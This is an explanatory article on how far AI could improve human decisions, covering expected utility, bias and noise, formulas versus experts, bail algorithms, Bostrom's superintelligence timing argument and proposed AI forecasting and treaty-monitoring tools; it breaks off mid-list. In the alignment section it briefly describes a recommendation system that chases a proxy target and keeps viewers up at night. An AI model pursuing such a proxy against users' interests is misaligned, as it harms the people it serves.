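# How far advanced AI could improve human decisions, and under what conditions

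## What counts as a better decision

AI-assisted decision-making uses artificial intelligence to inform, share or take over decisions that people would otherwise make on their own. Examples include a bank's automatic check on a card payment, a program that reads X-rays alongside a radiologist, and a chatbot that someone consults about a job offer. People misjudge facts, contradict themselves and one another, and often fail to do what they know they should, so a machine that makes fewer mistakes is appealing. How far advanced AI could improve human decisions is disputed, partly because people disagree about what "better" means. A decision can go wrong at several points, and AI that fixes a problem at one point may not fix those at the others.

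### Forecast, valuation and action

A decision has three parts: a forecast of what each option will lead to, a valuation of those results, and the action itself. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, combines the first two in one sum. For an act *A* with possible outcomes *o*,

EU(*A*) = Σ P_A(*o*) × U(*o*)

Here P_A(*o*) is the probability that outcome *o* follows if one does *A*, and U(*o*) is the outcome's utility, a number for how good it is. Under the theory, the best act is the one with the highest total.

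The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the sum with a long walk on a day when the chance of rain is 60%, and gives two sets of utilities for it. Suppose that two walkers hold one set each:

| | Utility if it rains (60%) | Utility if it stays dry (40%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First walker takes umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| First walker leaves it | 0 | 10 | 4 |
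| Second walker takes umbrella | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Second walker leaves it | 2 | 8 | 4.4 |

Two walkers have the same forecast and rank the outcomes in the same order: dry with free hands, then dry with an umbrella, then wet. The second minds getting wet less, so the first should carry an umbrella once the chance of rain passes 50%, and the second only once it passes 67%. If the chance is between those figures, the first should take an umbrella and the second should leave it at home. A better forecast helps a walker if it moves the chance of rain across their threshold, but it can't determine the threshold, which depends on how much they mind getting wet.

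*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) uses "judgment" to mean working out what each outcome is worth. In its example of card fraud, a bank that is certain a payment is fraudulent needs to know only that refusing fraud is better than approving it. A bank that is unsure must also know how much it loses by turning away an honest customer and how much it loses by approving a fraudulent payment. Uncertainty makes the exact values matter, so better prediction can reduce the work of judgment without eliminating it. Similarly, in medicine, a scan may show a liver mass with a 66.6% chance of being benign and a 33.3% chance of being malignant, and the doctor and patient still have to weigh an invasive biopsy against the risk of leaving a cancer untreated.

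That model assumes that only humans can supply judgment. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb defended this assumption on the ground that no AI at the time could infer a person's utilities outside rudimentary experiments. Their earlier book, *Prediction Machines* (2018), states it flatly as a fact. Chatbots now offer opinions on what a user ought to care about when asked, but we need evidence to judge how good those opinions are.

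People also make mistakes in valuing outcomes. A buyer may know exactly how long the commute from a new house will take and still misjudge how much it will bother him. More accurate traffic data would not prevent that mistake. One could also call it a bad forecast about himself, since the line between forecast and valuation is not sharp.

A better decision also has to lead to action. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, an essay from an organisation that gives career advice, distinguishes cases in which societies misunderstand the facts or fail to see trouble coming from cases in which they know of a problem but do too little or cannot coordinate a response. A better forecast does not fix the second kind of failure. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), an American guide for heads of transport agencies, makes a similar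 distinction. It says a decision should fit the facts, fit the decision-maker's values, and be practical, because a choice that fully meets the first two criteria can still be disastrous if it comes too late or if politicians, staff or the public will not accept it. It also says decision-makers should be ready to change course when facts or values change.

### Bias and noise

A set of judgements can also be biased, noisy or both. Bias is error that leans the same way on average, and noise is unwanted scatter among judgements that should agree. Sentences for a crime are biased if judges as a group punish it too harshly, and noisy if one judge gives a month and another gives seven years for the same offence.

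That definition specifies "unwanted" variation because some variation is welcome. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, the psychologist says that nobody wants all film reviewers to be identical. Variation is a fault when an organisation intends its members to judge alike, as a court system or an insurer does. Noise is easy to overlook because nobody can see it in a single judgement. Executives at one insurance company expected their underwriters to differ by about 10% on the same case, but they differed by about 55%. An organisation can measure noise by giving the same case to several interchangeable employees and comparing their answers. Unlike measuring bias, this doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

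A simple identity ties the two together:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The mean squared error is the average of the squared errors, bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. If something is worth 100 and three valuers put it at 90, 110 and 130, their errors are −10, +10 and +30. The bias is the average of these, 10. The squared errors are 100, 100 and 900, so the mean squared error is 366.7. The estimates differ from their mean of 110 by −20, 0 and +20, and the average of the squares of these differences, 266.7, is the noise squared. Adding the bias squared, 100, gives the mean squared error of 366.7.

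A formula that always gives 112 has a bias of 12, larger than the valuers' 10, but it has no noise, so its mean squared error is 144, which is lower than theirs. This consistency is one reason simple formulas have done well against experts in many comparisons. But a formula that always gave 120 would have a mean squared error of 400, higher than the valuers'. If the three valuers averaged their estimates to get 110, their mean squared error would fall to 100, lower than that of the formula that gives 112, but this would mean paying three people for one answer.

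Squaring errors is a choice about values, because it makes one large error count for more than several small ones and treats an estimate that is too high as just as bad as one that is too low. A doctor who fears a missed cancer more than a needless biopsy weighs these errors differently, so the most accurate system by this measure may not be the best one for her.

Organisations can reduce noise with rules as simple as a checklist. Kahneman's example is the Apgar score, a short scale for the health of newborn babies, which he credits with removing nearly all the noise among physicians. People do not always welcome such rules. A 1984 US law led to mandatory sentencing guidelines for federal judges. Kahneman says that when the guidelines became advisory in 2005, noise returned roughly to its former level and the judges were happier.

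### Good decisions that end badly

A 55-year-old man has had to stop work because of a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. He decides to have it. Even if the figure of 70 applies only to those who survive surgery, he can expect 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years with the operation, compared with 10 without it, and less pain. For most people that is a good decision, even if the patient dies from the operation.

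Aiyer, Kam and colleagues gave this case to 692 people online (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023). All of them read the same facts, but some were told that the operation had succeeded and others that it had failed. Those told it had failed rated the decision 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations worse, a large effect by the conventions of psychology. The effect was still 0.64 standard deviations among participants who said that outcomes should not count. The study repeated a 1988 experiment that had only 20 participants, and provides much stronger evidence for this tendency, which psychologists call outcome bias.

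Poker players call the mistake of judging a decision by its outcome "resulting". The correct play may have only a 51% chance of winning, so a player who always chooses correctly can still lose almost half the time. Ronald Howard, who helped found the discipline of decision analysis in 1964, also says in Stanford Engineering's *Stanford Professor Ron Howard shares honors for pioneering ‘decision analysis’* that one cannot rate a decision by how it turned out.

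Over many decisions, though, luck tends to even out. If someone repeats the same gamble often enough, the law of large numbers makes it overwhelmingly likely that the average gain per round will come close to the expected value. Researchers who compare people with machines therefore score them over many cases, by one of three yardsticks:

- Accuracy compares forecasts or diagnoses with the truth. A related test is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often one is right: it should rain on about 60% of the days to which a forecaster gives a 60% chance. Neither covers anything beyond the forecast.
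- Outcomes are what people end up with, such as survival or income. They reflect all three parts of a decision, but luck blurs them and some take years to appear.
- Expected value comes from a calculation in advance, and is only as good as the probabilities and utilities that go into it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records objections to the appeal to the long run. One is that people choose a career or a spouse a few times at most. Another is that repeated trials may affect one another, as when a failed course of antibiotics makes the next less likely to work. A single AI system may advise millions of people on their careers, which supplies the many cases that no individual has. But its mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If it misjudges one kind of applicant, it will tend to do so every time, and the error will not average out.

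If utility only expresses an individual's preferences, there is no clear way to compare Alice's gain with Bob's loss, so deciding what is "better" for a hospital or a country requires a further judgement about whose values count and how to weigh people against each other.

### Advice, division of labour and delegation

People can use AI in a decision in three ways. With advice, the system offers a forecast or recommendation and the person decides. In a division of labour, the person and the system handle different sub-tasks. With delegation, the system decides or acts without the person making each individual decision. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compare advice and delegation using examples from driving. A light that warns of a car in the blind spot leaves the driver to choose whether to turn, while a self-driving car makes the turn itself.

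The boundaries are less clear in practice. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) counts leaving the AI's output unrevised as delegation. By that definition, a doctor who signs every recommendation unread has delegated, regardless of hospital policy. By contrast, participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want from AI in daily life and at work, often described an arrangement in which the system would do most of a task and they would keep authority at the important points. A long-standing scheme by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, summarised in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), helps to sort such cases by listing four functions that a machine can take over to varying degrees: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out.

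Whether AI helps depends on what it is compared with. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, use two comparisons. Augmentation means that a person with AI performs better than the person alone. Synergy means that a person with AI performs better than either the person or the AI alone. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70 of 100 patients correctly, an AI system 85, and the doctor with the system's advice 80. This is augmentation without synergy, and on accuracy alone, these patients would do best if the system diagnosed them without the doctor. Vaccaro and colleagues also found augmentation without synergy on average.

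Advice can also make a person's decisions worse. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, call this impairment and identify correlation neglect as one cause. Correlation neglect means treating two opinions as independent evidence when they rest on the same information. If a patient has a 10% chance of having a disease and a test result multiplies the odds by nine, the odds rise from 1:9 to 1:1, a probability of 50%. An AI system given the same result also reports 50%, which adds no information, so the doctor should stay at 50%. If she treats the report as new evidence, she multiplies the odds by nine again and arrives at 90%. In the paper's model, advice does harm exactly when the loss from such misuse exceeds the value of what the AI adds to what the person already knew.

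### The systems and their aims

Much of the recent argument concerns large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and can answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. ChatGPT and Claude are built on LLMs. Advanced AI is a broader term for AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across many kinds of intellectual work. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, and nobody has built it.

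Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what the people it serves want it to pursue. It can fail when developers use a proxy objective, a measurable target in place of what matters. A video service may want satisfied viewers but train its recommendation system on hours watched, because hours are easy to count. The system may then learn to keep people up at night. The fault is in valuation, so better forecasting would only make the system more effective at increasing hours watched.

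### Three positions and five questions

On the most hopeful view, highly capable AI could remove much human error and solve problems that have defeated people; 80,000 Hours, which shares the hope but also warns of misuse, looks to AI fact-checkers, forecasting systems and negotiation tools. Others reply that the benefit depends on the system's goals and on its grasp of what people need. Still others hold that human judgement should keep a place even beside a better predictor, whether because people can catch the machine's errors or because deciding for oneself has a worth of its own. These views differ partly over values, but they also part on five questions of fact:

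1. How predictable are the results of decisions, for any forecaster?
2. Do people with AI decide better than either does alone?
3. Does AI advice improve medical care and patients' health?
4. Do AI advisers serve what people want and need?
5. Can people check AI advice, and keep their own skill while they rely on it?

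## The case that machines judge better than people

People who expect machines to improve on human judgement can point to seventy years of studies comparing experts with formulas. Psychologists took an expert's prediction about a person and a formula's prediction from the same facts, then checked both against what happened. The formula usually did at least as well as the expert, and it was often simple enough to calculate by hand.

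### Meehl and his successors

Paul Meehl, an American psychologist who also treated patients, began the argument with his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which distinguished two ways of combining facts. In the clinical method, someone thinks the case over, perhaps discusses it with colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. A loan officer who goes by experience is using this method too. In the statistical or mechanical method, a fixed rule such as an equation turns the facts into a prediction. About 20 studies had compared the two methods by 1954, and the formula had equalled or beaten the expert in every one, according to Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996).

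Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl restated the case in the journal *Science* in 1989, when there were nearly 100 such studies. They wrote that a fair comparison must give the expert and the formula the same information and test the formula on new cases, since any formula looks good on the cases used to build it.

Their first explanation for the result is that a formula gives the same answer to the same case every time, while an expert's answer can shift with fatigue, mood, the previous case or the order in which the facts arrive. A statistical formula also weighs each cue by how well it has predicted the outcome in the past. Experts rarely get the feedback needed to do this. A psychologist may never hear what became of a patient, and some predictions help make themselves come true. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, gives the example of a waiter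 who expects a table to tip badly, serves it less carefully, gets a small tip and concludes that he is a good judge of customers.

The argument is that experts are worse than a formula at combining the facts they have. A person may still know something about a case that the formula leaves out, and Meehl discussed such exceptions.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the best-known review of the evidence, pooled 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about human health and behaviour with those of a formula. On average the formula was about 10% more accurate. Depending on the analysis, the formula did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the expert in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. The formula's advantage held across different tasks, kinds of expert, levels of experience and types of data. Experts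 did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, which counts against the view that meeting a person gives the expert an edge.

Advocates sometimes overstate these results. In a 1996 preface quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that clinicians did better in no more than 5% of studies, slightly below the lowest of the figures from 2000. A formula that ties with experts about half the time and beats them by 10% on average is a modest improvement in accuracy. But even when it only ties, the formula saves time, because it takes a second to run and a case conference takes an afternoon.

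### Why crude formulas do so well

A formula can predict better than people even if nobody has worked out the best weights for it. Dawes compared several ways of making predictions on the same data sets. The figures below are correlations between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

| Prediction | Experts or other judges | Formula copied from the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best-fitting weights, tried on new cases |
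|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a psychiatric patient is neurotic or psychotic | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Lecturers' later ratings of Oregon graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

To copy a judge, researchers find the weights that best reproduce many of the judge's past predictions. Henry Wallace, later US vice-president, proposed doing this in 1923 with people who judged corn. The copy then predicts new cases in the judge's place. It uses no information that the judge lacks, yet on average it did better than the judges in every row. Psychologists at first thought this was because the copy kept the judge's wisdom and removed the noise.

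The judges' own sense of how much each cue mattered added little to the accuracy of the copies. Dawes had reported this earlier, in a bulletin titled *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972). For each set of data, he and Bernard Corrigan put the cues on a common scale, made sure that each counted in the right direction (higher test scores had to raise the predicted grade) and chose the weights at random. They did this 10,000 times. The random formulas predicted about as well as the copies, and formulas with equal weights did better still.

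This works because moderate errors in the weights cost little. Suppose that two cues, X and Y, are unrelated to each other and on the same scale, and that the best possible formula is 2X + Y. Its scores correlate with those of plain X + Y at

3 / (√2 × √5) ≈ 0.95

So if the best formula correlates .50 with the outcome, an equally weighted one correlates about .47. Even swapping the weights, to X + 2Y, gives a formula that correlates .80 with the best one and so .40 with the outcome. Getting the direction of a cue wrong would do far more damage, but experts usually know the direction.

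Equal weights can even predict better than weights fitted to past data, because fitted weights are unreliable when the sample is small. Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitting is worthwhile only with at least 15 or 20 past cases per cue. Fitted weights predicted clearly better for the 861 psychiatric patients, where 11 cues meant about 78 patients per cue. The Illinois sample had only 90 students and 10 cues, or nine students per cue, and equal weights predicted better.

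His most memorable formula is how often a couple make love minus how often they fight. Of 30 happily married couples, 28 made love more often than they argued, while all 12 unhappy couples argued more. In a further study of 27 people, the difference correlated at .40 with how happy they said they were. A Texas study found a correlation of .81, but the couples rated their happiness after counting, which could have affected their answers. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, passes on the warning that one woman decided to file for divorce after looking at her tally.

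Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The Oregon admissions committee's .19 is based on 23 students, because the committee had changed its rating scale and Dawes could not use the other 88. The pattern across several data sets is more convincing than the Oregon gap alone.

Defenders of experts often reply that the studies tested the wrong experts. In the psychiatric study, only 5 of the 29 clinicians beat equal weights and none beat the fitted formula, so the average was not hiding a clinician who could outdo the formula. Bank loan officers did better against formulas. A researcher asked 43 of them to identify which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, and they classified 74% of the firms correctly, slightly more than formulas modeled on their own judgments. A later reanalysis with rescaled figures put the formulas ahead. Comparing each firm's assets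 with its liabilities got 80% right, and only nine of the officers did better.

Dawes thought people were still needed to choose the cues and turn messy evidence into numbers, and that they were good at both. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, recorded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of each case. The ratings had practically no relation to how long patients lived, but a formula using the features the same doctors had recorded did predict survival, which suggests that they had noticed the right things but combined them badly.

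### What a noise audit finds

Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein popularised this tradition in *Noise* (2021). They argue that organisations worry about bias but overlook noise, which may do as much damage, and that simple formulas succeed largely because they remove noise. Their main tool is the noise audit, which compares different people's judgments of the same case and showed how far the insurance underwriters differed.

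In a 1981 audit, 208 federal judges in the United States each read 16 invented cases and chose sentences. The judges all agreed on whether to send the offender to prison in only 3 cases. In one case where the average term was 1.1 years, one judge chose 15 years. The average sentence across the study was 7 years, and two judges chosen at random would differ by an average of 3.8 years on the same case.

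The book splits this scatter into two parts. Level noise comes from some judges being harsher than others across the board. Pattern noise comes from judges differing over which cases deserve harshness, as when one is hard on fraud and lenient on robbery and a colleague is the reverse. They combine as squares:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

In the sentencing study, each part of the noise had a standard deviation of about 2.4 years, so the total was √(5.76 + 5.76), or about 3.4 years. Telling the harshest judges to be more lenient would therefore leave half of the squared noise, while applying a formula to every case would remove all of it.

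These were summaries on paper, and judges may behave differently with a defendant in front of them. An audit shows that a defendant's sentence can depend heavily on which judge is on duty, but it can't show that a formula would choose better sentences, because there is no correct sentence to compare with.

### Jail or release

Accuracy is easier to test in bail decisions. After an arrest, an American judge has to decide whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and that decision depends on a prediction. Under New York law at the time of the best-known study, judges were supposed to consider only whether the defendant would return to court.

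Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied the records of about 758,000 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013, for whom New York City judges had to decide on release before trial. The judges released just under 74% of them, and about 15% of those released later missed a court date. The researchers trained an algorithm on part of the data to find which combinations of age, current charge and criminal record were associated with missed court dates. The algorithm did not use race. They then used it to estimate the risk for defendants whose cases were not in the training data.

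Judges released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm ranked as riskiest to release. Of those they released, 56% missed a court date and police arrested 63% for a new offence. Judges also jailed many people whom the algorithm ranked as low risks.

The researchers next simulated a rule that would release as many people as the judges did but choose them by estimated risk. They calculated that missed court dates would fall by up to 24.7%, from about 11.3 to 8.5 per 100 defendants. Or the city could jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no rise in missed court dates, cutting the share of defendants in jail from about 26% to 15%. The researchers call these effects on "crime", but in this simulation the word means failing to appear in court. They also report reductions in every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, and say that a suitable rule could achieve its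 gains while reducing racial disparities.

### The outcomes nobody saw

These estimates are subject to the selective-labels problem. The data include outcomes only for defendants whom judges released. Nobody knows whether the jailed defendants would have come back to court, and the judges did not choose whom to jail at random.

Imagine 100 defendants with identical files. Fifty come to the hearing with a relative who promises to get them to court. The judge releases those fifty, and 10% fail to appear. The judge jails the other fifty, half of whom would have failed to appear. An algorithm trained on the released group's files and outcomes will estimate a 10% risk for all 100 defendants. If the court released everyone based on that estimate, it would expect 10 missed appearances and get 30. The algorithm would appear to outperform the judge because the judge had already removed the riskier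 defendants from its data.

Dawes's admissions study has a similar flaw. Lecturers could rate only the students the committee had admitted. These were the applicants it had liked best, so its ratings of them probably differed little, which lowers the correlation between those ratings and later success.

Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with the problem partly by using differences between judges. Defendants in New York are assigned to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar people. The researchers took the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released and had the algorithm choose which of them to jail, riskiest first, until it was jailing as many people as a stricter judge. Everyone it picked had actually been released, so the researchers knew how each had behaved. The algorithm needed to jail only about half as many extra people as the stricter judges did to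 achieve the same drop in missed court dates.

This comparison is the most reliable part of the study, but it can only show which additional defendants to jail. It cannot show what would happen if a court released people whom even lenient judges jail, so the headline figures depend on an assumption about those people. The researchers first assumed that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, and still found gains under more pessimistic assumptions.

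As in the earlier study of corn judges, the researchers also built an algorithm to predict the courtroom judges' own decisions, using only the case files. Releasing people according to these predictions gave better results than the judges' actual decisions. If the judges had been making good use of what they saw in the courtroom, predictions based only on the files should have led to worse results. Impressions of the defendant therefore seem to have added more noise than information, at least in this court.

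The study is a simulation that assumes the court would follow the ranking. A real judge would probably receive it as advice and could ignore it. Judges may also care about things the algorithm did not predict, such as the effect of jail on a defendant's children, and an accurate prediction of the wrong outcome can lead to a bad decision. Two of the researchers later argued in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) that human error leaves much room for improvement, but that a carelessly built algorithm can fail to deliver it.

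Algorithms in actual use have a less impressive record. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have consulted for more than a million defendants, draws on over 130 variables. According to *Psychological AI*, it predicts reoffending no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. The paper suggests replacing such tools with another formula that has fewer variables and rounded weights, so the finding is an argument against complexity and does not support unaided human judgement.

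Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, reran the experiment behind that comparison. Laypeople and algorithms again did about equally well under conditions like the original ones, in which participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. On three other datasets, algorithms predicted better than people. Their lead was especially large when participants got no immediate feedback, and they also did better when both had more information. The version without feedback is closer to real bail decisions, because judges have to wait weeks or months to learn what a defendant did, if they ever do.

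### From formulas to advanced AI

Those who expect advanced AI to judge much better than people see the formulas as a weak precursor. Dawes's formulas needed a person to choose the cues and record them as numbers. An LLM can read a doctor's notes or an interview transcript and pick out the cues itself. It can also reason about an unusual case, so it might notice a fact that should overturn the usual prediction. On this view, formulas have combined evidence better than people for decades, and AI will soon end people's advantage in gathering and interpreting it.

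The studies in this tradition lend some support to that expectation. If machines beat people when both have a fuller set of facts, as Lin and colleagues found, then systems that can take in more of the available evidence have more to gain from it. Experts who had interview data did poorly, which suggests that people could make better use of unstructured evidence. But these studies compared how well people and machines combine cues. A person had usually done the reading and coding beforehand, so we can't infer from the results how well a machine would do that work. Finding out requires direct tests on scans, notes and conversations.

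The older studies also had an answer to check against, such as a grade, a diagnosis or a bankruptcy, and it usually came fairly soon. There is no such answer to whether someone should change careers or a government should sign a treaty. Dawes anticipated this objection and replied that critics had had 25 years to find a distant or important outcome on which experts did better than formulas, and had failed to produce one. His reply is fair for outcomes that someone could eventually measure, but it does not help where people disagree about what would count as success.

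He was willing to use formulas there too. In the 1970s the Denver police wanted a new bullet, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Two researchers asked the policymakers what a bullet ought to achieve and had ballistics experts rate the candidates on each aim: stopping an attacker, not causing serious injury and not endangering bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on how much each aim mattered, so the researchers weighted them equally. The winning bullet stopped attackers better and injured people less than the one in use, and the city adopted it. Separating facts from values this way was an improvement on the public quarrel. But nobody had shown that equal weights were right. They were a compromise that everyone could accept, and accuracy at predicting grades is not evidence that a machine would choose better weights for a city.

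A formula can beat experts and still predict poorly. A dean once complained to Dawes that a formula's predictions had a correlation of only .4 with students' later success, against .2 for the admissions committee's, and that "twice nothing is nothing." The formula explained 16% of the variance and the committee 4%. Dawes replied that 16% is better than 4% and asked why anyone assumed that the other 84% was predictable. A more powerful system will increase the lead over experts only if the evidence contains predictive information that the formula missed.

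The explanation for the formulas' success also fits LLMs imperfectly. An equation gives identical answers to identical cases, but an LLM normally chooses its words partly by chance, so it may give different answers to the same question. Rewording the question or reordering the options can also change its advice. Its judgements do not come from weights fitted to the outcomes of similar cases, unless its developers have trained it on those outcomes. It never gets tired, and its operators can remove most of the randomness, but its sensitivity to wording is a kind of noise that Meehl's equations did not have. An organisation can measure this noise with the same audit it would use on its staff, by giving the LLM one case many times in different words.

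## The case that advanced AI could solve problems people have failed to solve

Meehl's formulas beat experts at questions that experts could already answer moderately well. Some writers think advanced AI could do far more, such as cure diseases that doctors have been unable to cure, help countries avoid wars that leave both sides worse off, and get governments to act on threats they have ignored. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who became known for warning that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, makes the most sweeping version of this argument.

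### A risky operation

Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a superintelligence with the right aims could remove or reduce many other threats to human survival. It could speed up medical research until doctors could cure every disease and reverse ageing. It could also advise governments on the likely results of major decisions, help them avoid wars and counter new biological weapons. Without it, about 170,000 people will go on dying every day, and he expects the danger from other powerful technologies to grow.

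Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person takes a pointless risk. In Bostrom's comparison, a patient with advanced coronary disease may die on the operating table, but without the operation he can expect to live only a few more months. Whether and when to operate depends on how dangerous the surgery is, whether a more skilful surgeon may become available, and how much better the patient's life would be afterwards.

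The simplest model in the paper offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. It makes three assumptions:

- Without superintelligence, people alive today have 40 more years on average. This is roughly the difference between global life expectancy, 73, and the median age, a little over 30.
- With it, everyone would permanently face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. That gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years.
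- The launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately.

Launching then raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds whenever *x* is below about 97%. If the risk is 20%, people can expect 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 more years with a launch and 40 without one. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the highest risk worth taking would fall to 33%. A 20% risk would still pass, but narrowly, with 48 years against 40.

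The assumed 1,400 years account for nearly all of this result. The paper works out how much risk would be worth taking if a superintelligence could stop ageing, but does not try to show that it could.

Most of the paper is about timing. Waiting gives safety researchers time to lower the risk, but people die in the meantime, so the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would save fewer expected years of life than the delay would lose. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and safety work cuts the remaining risk by 5% a year. The paper's formula then puts the best launch date about nine years from now, when the risk is still 32%. More elaborate versions allow for risk aversion, a better quality of life after the launch, and faster safety progress once researchers can test the finished system. Bostrom tentatively advises developing the technology quickly and being ready to pause briefly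 before fully deploying it.

### Whose lives count

The calculation counts only people who are alive now, so it gives no weight to the later generations who would never exist if a launch killed everyone. The simplest model also values a person's thousandth year as much as their tenth, and ignores that old and sick people have more to gain from haste than young and healthy ones. Later models in the paper deal with those two points but still leave out future generations. Bostrom adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Nobody controls the launch date, and a badly designed pause could drive development into secret or military programmes.

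Leaving out future generations makes a large difference. Suppose that humanity's survival is worth an extra *F* years to each person alive today, and that humanity would survive without superintelligence. Launching is then better only if

*x* < 1,360 / (1,400 + *F*)

The limit is the original 97% if *F* is zero, 49% if *F* is 1,400, and 10% if *F* is 12,200. Other threats of extinction would raise these limits again. Someone who cares a great deal about future generations could accept every medical assumption in the paper and still refuse a launch that the paper supports.

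The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the main influences on his thinking about AI, was appalled by Bostrom's paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it reduces what people want to their own well-being, when many people, himself included, also care about what happens after they die. He thinks, without citing a survey, that most ordinary people would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He also objects that the paper never mentions consent, and argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He calls the paper's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", because it would let Bostrom publish a case for haste and then disown it.

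Bostrom has answered similar complaints from other readers online. He regards the interests of existing people as only one part of a fuller moral view, and thinks it useful to work out what each part implies, as he did in earlier papers that gave great weight to future generations. When a reader complained that the surgery comparison leaves the patient no say, Bostrom replied that one can set out the odds of an operation and still leave the choice to the patient. He conceded that people may quote the paper carelessly.

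Another reader pointed out that the simplest model doesn't distinguish between a 97% chance that everyone dies and a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest long lives. Most people would find the second option monstrous. Bostrom replied that he had never called a 97% risk acceptable, since the figure is only the point at which life expectancy stops rising. He also thought that killing people by lottery might differ morally from allowing technology to advance. He is right about what the model shows, but the paper's abstract says that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", which a reader could reasonably take as advice.

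The argument also depends on the system wanting to help, and greater capability does not guarantee that.

### Tools for knowing and tools for coordinating

A more modest argument does not require superintelligence. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) proposes that people build AI tools to help them handle the dangers of more powerful AI. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote the essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, and 80,000 Hours bases much of its own case on it. Both the essay and 80,000 Hours divide the tools that would improve decisions into two groups.

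Tools for knowing would help people see what is true and what is likely to happen. They include forecasting systems, fact-checkers and programs that help people reason about ethics. If two rival governments trusted the same forecasting system because of its record, they might come to expect the same things, which would remove one source of conflict. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes a possible tool that would let people type in a question about the future, as they would into a search engine, and get an answer as good as a superforecaster's (someone with one of the best records in forecasting tournaments). The ethical tools are harder to judge because there is no record of correct answers to compare them with.

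Tools for coordinating would help people who understand a problem but can't agree on what to do about it, or can't trust one another to do it. An AI system could compare thousands of possible bargains when human negotiators have time to explore only a few, and it could use information that each side would refuse to show the other. Other systems could check whether countries were keeping to a treaty, as arms inspectors do, but with less risk of leaking sensitive information.

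Companies will build some of these tools anyway, since a good forecast is worth money to a trader. The case for extra effort is that other tools might otherwise arrive too late. Researchers had proved the technology behind mRNA vaccines by the mid-2000s, according to 80,000 Hours, but the first COVID-19 vaccines that used it arrived only in late 2020. A similar delay could mean that treaty verification arrives after the weapons it should have controlled. Forethought suggests that about 30% of the people who work on threats to human survival should focus on these tools now, while 80,000 Hours would start with a few hundred people because it is unsure which projects would help and thinks some could do harm.

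Even an AI tool that works as intended might lose some of the benefit of people planning together. A reader of Forethought's newsletter who has worked in scenario planning, in which officials or managers imagine several possible futures, commented that much of the benefit comes from getting the right people in a room to think about the future. People who only receive a finished report might consider fewer options and care less about what they read.

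### An AI inspector at work

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2026), in *Design sketches for a more sensible world*, outline 19 tools, including a confidential monitor that would check whether people were keeping a promise without exposing their secrets. Imagine two AI companies that have agreed not to train any system above a certain size. Neither will let the other inspect its computers. The monitor would work roughly like this:

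1. The companies jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it should answer.
2. The first company gives the auditor its internal records, such as computer logs and electricity bills.
3. The auditor reads them all and asks for anything important that seems to be missing.
4. It writes a report answering the agreed questions, and both companies receive a copy.
5. The auditor's operator deletes the records.

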